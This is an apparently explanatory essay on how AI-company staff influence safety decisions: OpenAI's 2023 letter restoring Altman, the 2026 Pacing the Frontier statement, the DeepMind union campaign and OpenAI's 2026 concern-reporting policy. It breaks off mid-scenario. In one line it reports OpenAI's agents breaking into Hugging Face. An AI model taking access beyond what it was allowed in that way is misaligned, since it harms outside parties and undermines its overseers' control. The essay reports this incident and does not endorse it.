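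No one is known to have been punished for signing, but some employees are still worried. In a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), Liguori said her colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched, and two current employees would speak only anonymously. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation. But it has never promised to treat signing differently from disruption, and employees who remember the 2024 dismissals may not trust it to do so.

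## Staff letters that company leaders supported: OpenAI in 2023 and Pacing the Frontier in 2026

The Google staff who wrote to Sundar Pichai about the Pentagon wanted their leaders to give something up, but senior executives signed two other large staff letters. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down.

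### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors had a duty to the organisation's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On Friday 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman from that role, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example in public. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the effort to remove him, according to Fortune (2024). The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

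Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft. According to headlines listed alongside its article *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, The Information reported Nadella's announcement at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday and the staff's threat to quit at 6:49 a.m. In their letter, employees wrote that they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated him and Brockman. Sutskever, one of the directors whose resignation they demanded, also signed the letter.

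About 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter became public, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. Brockman later put the final share at about 95% and recalled that the rush to sign briefly crashed Google Docs, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed, though the staff had demanded his resignation too.

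Fortune (2023) credits the outcome to the threat of a brain drain and to Nadella's offer of a job for anyone who wanted to leave. Employees who quit usually lose their income, but Microsoft's offer removed most of that loss. Staying without Altman could have cost them more, because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. An employee hoping to sell $1 million of shares had a strong reason to want Altman back, whatever she thought of the board's complaint.

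Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and Sutskever had changed his mind, so the staff were only partly responsible for the reversal. But the remaining directors could hardly have run OpenAI with 5% of its employees.

### Pressure to sign

Some staff may not have signed freely. In December 2023, Business Insider reported, citing an unnamed employee, that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late Sunday night to urge them to sign. By that account, few of them wanted to work at Microsoft.

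In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. She also said some were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Bret Taylor, who had become chairman, replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman back. That doesn't answer Toner, because the 95% would include anyone who had signed out of fear. But Toner was not a neutral witness, since she had lost her board seat in the dispute.

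If anyone was at risk of retaliation in 2023, it was the staff who didn't sign. About 95% of OpenAI's 770 employees signed, leaving about 40 whom colleagues could identify from the names on the letter. Public accounts do not cover what happened to them afterwards.

Signing the letter also did not mean lasting confidence in Altman. By June 2024, Axios thought that continuing dissent suggested the company was less united than the letter had implied. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future superhuman AI, had publicly called on the board to resign. He left OpenAI six months later, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

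The episode is a reason not to assume that more power for staff means more safety. OpenAI's board was a standing body with the authority to stop a dangerous release, and the staff helped to break it up within five days of Altman's dismissal. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the directors had not dismissed him over the safety of OpenAI's products, so the staff did not overturn a safety decision. But any later board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive on safety has to consider that employees with shares to sell may help to break it up too.

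### The request to Washington

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, says AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up development until people can no longer understand or control the results. Its request was much less immediate than that of the OpenAI letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

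Published figures differ because the number of signers rose quickly. The site listed 1,134 on the first day and 1,171 soon afterwards, and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted a total of 1,324. The number of signers from OpenAI rose from 330 on the first day to 394.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with several of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment. Altman was not among the prominent signers, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributes that help to OpenAI's researchers. If the company itself negotiated the text,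 the statement that staff signed was partly a corporate position.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Approximate share of staff | Position of the company or its chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | The company endorsed the statement and its chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | The company endorsed the idea of pacing |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% of DeepMind's headcount | No immediate comment from the company |
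| Meta | 62 | About 0.1% | No comment from the company; its chief executive argued against tight control of AI |

The first three rows come from a count that used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The Meta figure comes from akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list made earlier the same day. More staff signed where leaders were more supportive. That may be because their support made signing feel safe, but Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, and most of Meta's employees don't work on AI.

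The leaders had a reason to agree with their staff. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, but both would score higher if they both slowed down than if they both raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios refers to. If an international agreement took 3 points from any company that raced, each would score higher by slowing down, whatever the other did. An executive can therefore sincerely want such an agreement while continuing to race without one.

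The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who was unconvinced: "It is their company. They could just stop." His objection is partly right. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company can evidently stop some work alone for a while. But it can't easily stay stopped while its rivals carry on. Other critics asked why China would wait, or suspected that the leading companies wanted rules to keep competitors out.

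The wording also helped to attract executives. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accused the signers of understating that danger with phrases such as "emerging risks", which could mean anything from today's security failures to human extinction. The blogger thezvi agreed that the text was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, because a stronger statement would have attracted fewer and less senior people. Both seem right. The broad support shows that many insiders wanted an option to slow down, but it gives little indication of how many would support using it.

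### Meta's chief scientist and its chief executive

Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote beside his signature that AI was advancing at a rate society might not be ready for. On the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told *The New York Times* that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". He proposed instead making "personal superintelligence" widely available, so that a few companies and governments could not control the future.

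Meta's signers come closest to a test of whether staff could safely sign against a leader's wishes. There is no public report of Meta punishing any of them. But Zhao was unusually hard to replace, some of the 62 signed anonymously, and Zuckerberg was arguing about AI policy in general, not telling staff not to sign. What happened to an ordinary engineer who signed by name would tell other Meta engineers more about their own risk.

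### What followed the statement

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost at once. OpenAI wrote that the world might one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Both companies had already moved in that direction. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI on 4 June. Altman spoke about slowing down in a podcast on the day the statement was published, and gave as his reason the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier.

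*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting the release of advanced models. It had suspended two of Anthropic's for several weeks and delayed the full launch of one of OpenAI's. By 7 August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) was describing a new federal process for advanced AI, with many details still confidential. The timing alone does not show that the signers brought about that process, since they wrote that they were building on work already under way to monitor new models.

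Congressman Ted Lieu used the Pacing the Frontier statement to promote a bill on an AI "kill switch", but he did not need the statement to think of the idea. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts that Amodei later called for "pacing the frontier" with independent evaluators placed inside AI companies. Amodei borrowed the phrase from the statement's title, but he had signed the statement because he already held a similar view.

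The statement's clearest effect may have been on what employees knew about each other's views. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help create common knowledge. An OpenAI engineer who privately favours a slowdown may assume that her counterparts at Anthropic would exploit one. Once hundreds of people at each company have signed, she knows that many of them share her worry, and they know that she knows this. That could make an agreement easier to negotiate, although the companies would still need a way to check that the others were keeping to it.

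In November, more than three months after the signers had asked for means of checking, these were still missing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that, as a first step, companies regularly report how much of their computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures.

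### Collecting names safely

Organisers of a staff letter have to show that the signers are real employees without exposing those who want to stay anonymous. They usually start by checking identities. An organiser can send a code to a signer's work email address, but that leaves a record on the employer's server. A photograph of a staff badge avoids this, but the signer has to trust the organiser to delete it.

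An organiser who checks signers' identities can publish their signatures without their names. *Pacing the Frontier* did this. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that all 1,134 of the first-day signers had passed an identity check, and that 267 of them are listed only as "Anonymous" with the name of their employer. This hides a signer's identity well at a company the size of Meta, but it might not at a start-up with 20 employees.

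Anonymous listing can also protect people who refuse to sign. If a list has many unnamed signers, a manager can't tell whether someone whose name is missing refused or signed anonymously. OpenAI's non-signers in 2023 would have been much less conspicuous if the list had included 200 unnamed colleagues.

Neither method helps with the problem of going first. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a solution to this kind of problem in *Information Escrows* (2012). In an escrow, a trusted third party holds information and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. In their main example, a victim of sexual harassment could deposit a sealed complaint, which the escrow agent would forward to the authorities only if a set number of others accused the same person.

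Callisto, an American nonprofit, put the idea into practice at colleges starting in 2015. A student could record an assault on its website and ask for the report to stay sealed until another student named the same attacker. By Callisto's own figures, about 15% of those who used the matching system found a match, so about 85% of the sealed reports stayed sealed, even though a match needed only two people. Callisto also found that victims who visited the site were at least five times as likely as other victims to report to their college. That figure probably overstates the site's effect, because someone who looks up a reporting site is already more likely to report.

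For a staff letter, each employee could give an escrow agent her name and the smallest number of other signers she would accept. The agent would publish the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. In Granovetter's example of 100 employees, changing one threshold left an open letter with a single signature. An escrow agent could publish all 100 names at once, because each employee would then have 99 co-signers, enough to meet her threshold.

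Escrow has its own dangers. A hacker could steal the sealed names, or a court could order the agent to hand them over. An employer could also deposit fake signatures to reach the threshold and expose the real signers, so an escrow needs reliable identity checks. If the organisers set one threshold for everyone, they can set it too high. If they require 500 signatures, a letter with 400 would never appear, even though 400 might have been enough. Escrow also does little to protect the person who sends colleagues the link, since she has to reveal herself to persuade them.

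No published account of *Pacing the Frontier* mentions an escrow threshold. Its organisers probably got part of the benefit of one by collecting names privately before they published. Bloomberg reported that the letter circulated before publication, and the site had over 1,000 signatures on its first day, so few signers had to be visibly among the first. But without a published threshold, early signers had to trust the organisers not to publish a short list. Many employees may not have minded that risk because Amodei and Pachocki were on the list.

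### What safe signing proves

Suppose one company never punishes staff for signing a letter, while another punishes one in five of those who sign against its wishes. If both companies' leaders support a letter, neither company will punish anyone for signing it. An employee at either one would see hundreds of colleagues sign safely, but she couldn't tell from this whether her company would punish staff for signing a letter its leaders opposed.

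Whether signers give their names is better evidence of how staff feel. About 24% of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous. When Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders in February 2026 to refuse some of the Pentagon's demands, about half the signers were anonymous, according to Engadget. All four people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 while working at OpenAI withheld their names. Staff seem to feel safer giving their names when their leaders agree with them, though the letters also differed in their subject and in who organised them. *Pacing the Frontier* lists one OpenAI employee only as "Roon", an online pseudonym, because the organisers thought it was cooler than the real name Roon had signed with.

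OpenAI dismissed one signer, Jasmine Wang, about two months later, but her signature is unlikely to be the reason, since hundreds of colleagues and the company's chief scientist had also signed.

A dispute at OpenAI earlier that summer comes closer to testing whether staff can dissent safely. On 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a forthcoming blog post about the company's views on AI policy and politics. Lovely (2026) draws on internal Slack messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* and reports that staff made Brockman retreat. These employees were opposing one of the most powerful people in the company, and they did so under their own names if they used their ordinary work accounts. Their later appraisals and promotions would be better evidence of how safe dissent is at OpenAI than all 394 signatures from its staff on *Pacing the Frontier*.

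## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

In 2018, Google staff petitioned the company and won a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google deleted the pledge in 2025 without their consent. Some DeepMind employees in London then began joining a union, hoping for an agreement that the company couldn't withdraw on its own. By early December 2026, Google had not recognised a union at DeepMind, and nobody had announced an official ballot on whether it must recognise one.

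### From a members' vote to a legal application

The organising began after the pledge disappeared in February 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report, *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). That April, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff had been trying to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for tech workers.

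On 5 May 2026 the CWU announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. It made the request jointly with Unite, one of Britain's largest unions. The figure is weak evidence of support among the whole staff, because only CWU members could vote and the union did not publish how many members it had at DeepMind or how many voted. If it had 300 members and all voted, 98% would be 294 people, or about 29% of a workforce of 1,000. If only half voted, it would be 147. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise", which was true in the sense that the staff as a whole had not voted.

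The unions gave Google ten working days to answer. On 19 May, Google declined to recognise them but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could agree to extend.

Nearly six months later they still had no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith from the start and had listened to supporters and opponents of the union.

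On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes in Great Britain. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December of an "upcoming" election, but the organisers had told colleagues only that they expected a ballot in the coming months. The committee must accept the application before a ballot can be held. The committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026), on Unite's application concerning the health research charity Cochrane, came 36 days after the union applied. At the same pace, the DeepMind decision would arrive around 18 December. An older entry on the committee's website, *CAC Outcome* (2025), concerns an application about Google UK that the same two unions had made by November 2025, so it can't be a ruling on the 2026 application.

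Accounts also differ on how many people the union would represent. WIRED, which saw the application, put the bargaining unit at roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Steinhorn gives 1,200, but she uses the same number for everyone in the London office. The figures probably differ because the unions did not propose to include the whole office, though the workforce may also have grown since the first estimate. The figure of 1,000 is better until the committee settles the unit. Bot Mutiny describes these employees as those who would "qualify for union membership", but anyone at DeepMind can already join a union, and the unit only determines whom the union bargains for.

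### The demands and Google's answers

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics oversight body, and give each employee the right to refuse on moral grounds to contribute to projects. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might also seek a seat in the company's reviews of ethics and new releases, or even on Alphabet's board.

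Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) does not list whistleblower protection among its demands, although a union agreement would be a good place for it. The campaign is mostly about who uses the technology, and much less about whether a model is dangerous in itself or has been tested enough. An ethics body could also consider those questions if its terms of reference allowed it.

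Google has responded to the demands on military work by defending it. A spokeswoman said in April that the company was proud to support national security and agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Google has not publicly offered an ethics body or a right of refusal in response to the campaign.

Google also says that some staff oppose the union, but Nolan, Steinhorn and Bot Mutiny quote only supporters. Researchers in high demand may oppose it because they expect to negotiate better pay on their own, and some of their colleagues presumably think that democracies should have the best military AI. An official ballot would be the first good evidence of how many DeepMind staff oppose the union.

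### How a British union wins recognition

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses and has at least 21 workers, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made this easier from 6 April 2026 (TAG Alliances, *UK Trade Union Law Changes from April 2026*). The unions applied after that date, so they benefit from the new thresholds.

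| Test | Before 6 April 2026 | Since 6 April 2026 | In a unit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union membership needed to apply | 10% of the unit | 10%, which ministers may lower to as little as 2% | 100 members |
| Evidence of wider support needed to apply | A majority would probably favour recognition | None | Previously, likely support from 501 people |
| Result needed in a ballot | A majority of votes, and "yes" votes from at least 40% of the unit | A majority of votes | Previously, at least 400 "yes" votes; now there is no minimum |

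Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* still tells staff that the unions have to show majority support, which was the old test.

Once the Central Arbitration Committee accepts an application, the two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the committee decides. The committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records that it accepted most applications that year, so an argument over the unit is often the employer's next chance to resist. UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, are organising through the same CWU branch as DeepMind's. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the staff had to go to a hearing in October because they could not agree with their employer on how to treat managers.

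The size of the bargaining unit can determine whether the application succeeds. Suppose the unions have 300 members among the 1,000 DeepMind staff, or 30%, which is well above the 10% threshold. If Google persuaded the committee that the unit should include all of its UK employees, about 7,000 people, the unions would need at least 400 more members among its other UK staff.

If the unit stays at 1,000 people and more than half are union members, the committee will usually order recognition without a ballot. If only 300 are members, the unions have to win a ballot. If 550 people voted, 290 for the unions and 260 against, Google would have to recognise them, although only 29% of the unit had voted in favour. Under the old rules, the unions would have lost that ballot because they needed at least 400 votes. If they lose under the new rules, they can't apply again for the same unit for three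 years.

The process can be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition. Further provisions of the 2025 Act should help unions reach voters sooner. *Trade unions*, a briefing by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes a duty on employers to provide information about workers in the unit within five working days of learning of an application, and a timetable for giving the union access to those workers.

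### Pay, hours and holidays

Winning the ballot would not give the unions a right to negotiate over military contracts. After a ruling for the unions, the two sides have 30 working days to agree on how they will bargain. If they fail, the committee can impose a procedure, but only for pay, hours and holidays. Google must then meet the unions to discuss those subjects, but it does not have to accept their proposals.

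In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a Google spokesperson says the company declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". Steinhorn's sources say Google now argues that staff can't negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. Google is right that the law can't force it to negotiate over these, but the law doesn't stop it from discussing them. The unions' petition asks for bargaining on pay, hours and holiday because those are the subjects on which the committee can order it.

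The unions could, for example, offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for a right to refuse work. Suppose the 1,000 staff earn £150,000 each on average and give up two percentage points of a rise. Google would save £3 million a year, roughly its parent company's revenue every six minutes. That saving alone would hardly persuade Google to accept a restriction it disliked, so the unions would need some other form of pressure.

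If Google did agree, British courts would normally treat its agreement with the union as not legally binding unless it stated in writing that it was. However, some of its terms could become part of each employee's own contract, which she could enforce. A right to refuse certain work could become one of these terms fairly easily, but a promise not to sell AI to any army has much less to do with the terms of her job, so Google might be able to drop it as freely as it dropped the 2018 pledge.

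### A right to refuse work on moral grounds

British law already gives one group a right of this kind. Under the Abortion Act 1967, health workers with a conscientious objection can refuse to participate in an abortion unless it is needed to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Two Catholic midwives in Glasgow argued that this right let them refuse to supervise staff who were caring for abortion patients, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it covered only hands-on work in the treatment.

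The same question would be harder at DeepMind. An engineer assigned to adapt a model for drones could identify the work she was refusing, but most of her colleagues improve Gemini, which Google sells to armies as well as other customers. Few people would use a right to refuse only projects built for a military customer, but a right to refuse all work that might help such a customer would let a Gemini researcher refuse nearly her entire job. A workable clause might let her move off identified projects and have an outside person decide disputed cases.

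Such a clause would do more to protect staff who refuse work than to change Google's decisions. Suppose 3 people on a team of 20 refuse to adapt a model for a military customer. Google could not lawfully dismiss them for refusing, but the other 17 could carry on or Google could bring in replacements. The project would stop only if nobody else could supply the three's skills in time. Refusing would also identify them to management, so the clause would have to cover appraisals and promotions as well as dismissal. One advantage is that an employee could use the right even if most of her colleagues disagreed.

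### Could a research strike work?

DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve Gemini or other core products. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union effort before resigning in October, told Steinhorn that AI companies can't withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance, though she added that she was not saying a strike was close. A research strike would not stop that maintenance. Customers could keep using the existing model, and months might pass before anyone outside the company saw a difference.

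Google would still mind a delay, because it is competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to release better models. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's human resources staff worry a great deal about people leaving, and that DeepMind has had no layoffs for years. That supports the claim that its researchers are hard to replace, but it doesn't show how many would join a strike, or whether colleagues at DeepMind's dozen or so other offices in North America and Europe could do their work. A strike by 30 people whom a training run depends on could hurt Google more than one by 300 people spread across many projects.

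A research strike also carries legal risk. British law protects official industrial action only if the union first wins a ballot and the dispute is mainly about employment matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a union from blocking a BBC broadcast of the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa, because its objection was political. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that the union might have had a proper trade dispute if it had demanded a contract term allowing staff to refuse such work. A House of Lords judge later rejected the idea that a union could so easily turn a political dispute into a trade dispute.

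The DeepMind unions would therefore face less legal risk striking for a right to refuse work than striking for an end to the Pentagon contract. But if a court decided that the dispute was really about military policy, Google could obtain an order against the strike, and strikers would lose their special protection from dismissal. Google could also refuse to pay people who did only part of their jobs.

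The organisers told Steinhorn that staff should unionise now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too. The worry is reasonable, because a three-week strike would disrupt a company less if its AI agents could keep experiments running for that long. For a time, though, automation might give the few people who direct those agents more bargaining power, since each would be responsible for more of the work. A right written into employment contracts this year would survive a later collapse in researchers' bargaining power, unless Google then persuaded them to sign new contracts.

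### How the campaign protects its organisers

Managers can usually identify the people who start a staff letter. The DeepMind organisers have tried to avoid this by working without a public leader, partly inspired by a Serbian student movement that did the same. Chadfield usually speaks for them in public. He works for the union, so Google can't dismiss him or mark down his appraisal.

The unions also promise that Google will not see who signed their petition. They share the names only with the committee or Acas for a confidential check. This works somewhat like the escrow schemes for staff letters. The ballot would also be secret.

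Even before an employer recognises a union, British law makes it unfair to dismiss someone for supporting the union's application for recognition. It also lets any worker bring a union official to a disciplinary hearing that could end in a formal warning or dismissal. The official can present the worker's case and sum it up, but can't answer questions on the worker's behalf. An employee accused of mishandling information, as Tomek Korbak was at OpenAI, would have someone at the hearing who did not report to the employer. The right is less useful if the employer dismisses the employee without a hearing, but skipping the hearing would make the dismissal harder to defend at a tribunal.

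Google is not known to have punished anyone for supporting the DeepMind union, but the staff WIRED interviewed withheld their names, and one cited fear of a backlash.

### Two other unions at Google

The Alphabet Workers Union has organised staff in the United States since January 2021 without recognition from Alphabet. It accepts both employees and contractors as members and did not ask for a company-wide election. It can advise members, publicise complaints and bring legal charges, but Alphabet doesn't have to negotiate with it.

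The Alphabet Workers Union's most successful campaigns have involved contractors. In 2023 a team in Texas that worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41–0 to join. Google refused to bargain, saying that Cognizant was the employer, and the team lost its work in early 2024 when Cognizant's contract with Google ended. Google said the contract had simply expired. The workers' jobs depended on a contract that Google did not have to renew. DeepMind's researchers are in a stronger position because Google employs them directly.

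In Britain, the union Prospect announced an agreement with Google on 2 November 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reports that the union may contact staff in person and online and hold sessions in Google's offices about union membership. Unions had gained a legal right of access to workplaces three days earlier, and Google said it made the agreement to comply with the law. Employers that keep refusing access risk fines of up to £500,000, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

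Access lets Prospect recruit members but not yet bargain for them, so it is much less than recognition. The union wants enough members to negotiate over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. These aims are closer to ordinary union business than the DeepMind demands are.

Prospect's effort could also block the CWU and Unite application, because the committee can't accept an application if the employer already recognises another independent union for any of the workers concerned. This could happen if Google voluntarily recognised Prospect for a group that included DeepMind staff before the committee accepted the application. There is no public sign that Google plans to do so, and its access agreement doesn't block the application.

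### Whom a union would speak for

Andreas Kirsch, one of the researchers who resigned from DeepMind in October, wrote an essay titled *Trust is not Governance*. The title fits his colleagues' experience, since they had relied on principles that management could delete. A recognised union could at least insist on regular meetings, and Google couldn't end the arrangement just because a new executive disliked it.

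But a union represents its members, and they may not want what safety researchers want. More than 4,500 people signed a petition for job protection that Google staff delivered to Sundar Pichai in July 2026, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). Its demands included voluntary exit offers before layoffs and guaranteed severance. More than 600 employees had signed the letter against classified military work. The comparison is rough, because asking for severance is less controversial than opposing the Pentagon, and the organisers of the military letter had only days to collect signatures before Google signed the deal. Still, it suggests that a union at Google would hear more from its members about job security than about the ethics of AI.

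Members might oppose a safety measure. If the union's ethics representatives wanted to delay a model's release by two months for extra testing, product staff with shares and bonuses at stake could vote them out. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their collective power to bring back Sam Altman rather than to demand more caution.

This objection only partly applies to the DeepMind campaign, because its organisers recruited on ethical grounds from the start, and people who joined for that reason may keep ethics on the union's agenda. That could change after recognition, when the union would represent everyone in the unit and Google's duty to negotiate would cover only pay, hours and holidays. If 50 of the 1,000 staff worked on safety, they would have 5% of the votes and could lose every internal election to colleagues with other priorities. The union could reserve a seat for safety staff on its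 negotiating committee, or press for an ethics body whose members serve fixed terms and don't need majority support for each objection they raise.

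## Reporting policies and safety committees run by AI developers

The DeepMind unions are still waiting for a ballot, but employees worried about a model can already use the channels their employer runs. Most of the large Western developers have a hotline or a policy on raising concerns, and some have a committee that reviews safety before a release. How much these help depends on who reads the report and what that person must do in response.

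### OpenAI's policy of January 2026

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It generally doesn't apply to former employees, so a researcher who leaves the San Francisco office can't rely on it for later reports. An appendix extends the policy to former employees, job applicants and shareholders in the European Union.

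OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and handles the two very differently. Misconduct mostly means breaking the law or a company policy. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if everyone has followed the rules. The company's examples include weak safeguards against misuse, gaps in its launch process, and failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities.

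| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who looks into it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they decide | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
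| Who else may hear of it | The manager who agrees the outcome, and sometimes the board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| What the reporter hears | An acknowledgement, normally within 2 business days, and an update, normally within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended |

OpenAI adds that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation.

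OpenAI started its Integrity Line hotline in April 2024, according to its post announcing the policy (OpenAI, 2026). The Compliance team manages the hotline and can exchange messages with someone who files a report without learning their name. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith or helps someone else report. The reporter's belief must be reasonable but doesn't have to be right. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exception matters because poor appraisals were a common reprisal in the survey of US federal employees. A reporter who gets a bad review can argue that the feedback wasn't honest, but she would first have to persuade her employer.

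Staff may also go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI. The policy does not give them the same freedom to approach journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, except that EU staff have a limited legal right to go public. Confidentiality agreements still bar staff from revealing trade secrets except in a legally protected report.

OpenAI's policy lists improper access to systems and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and the company expects staff to report both. The Compliance team may therefore receive both a researcher's warning about a model and a complaint about how she shared it.

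### What changed from 2024

OpenAI has expanded its *Raising Concerns Policy* from three pages in 2024 to thirteen. In 2024 the company referred complaints about its product or policy decisions to the team in charge of the subject, and gave feedback case by case to the people who raised them. Under the new version, safety concerns have their own route, which can lead to the board.

The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but the 2026 policy omits this rule. A manager who compared the wording of a report with his team's emails would have broken the 2024 policy. Under the 2026 policy, the reporter would have to argue that the manager's search was meant to discourage people from speaking up.

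The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports people who report dangers from inside AI companies, had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had started the revision before the critique arrived.

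OpenAI's policy still has serious gaps. Employees may be unable to enforce its promises in court where no statute backs those promises. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the company's lawyers and executives. People who report concerns cannot appeal the outcome, and only the EU appendix requires their consent before anyone reveals their identity.

AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention several duties under California's SB 53, including monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI must meet these duties anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect monthly updates. AIWI praised the new deadlines for replying to reporters but didn't mention that they appear only in the procedure for misconduct.

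### A report about a missing test

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday, a tester discovers that her team skipped one of three tests she believes the Preparedness Framework requires. Her manager tells her the other two were enough. On Tuesday, she writes to the Integrity Line.

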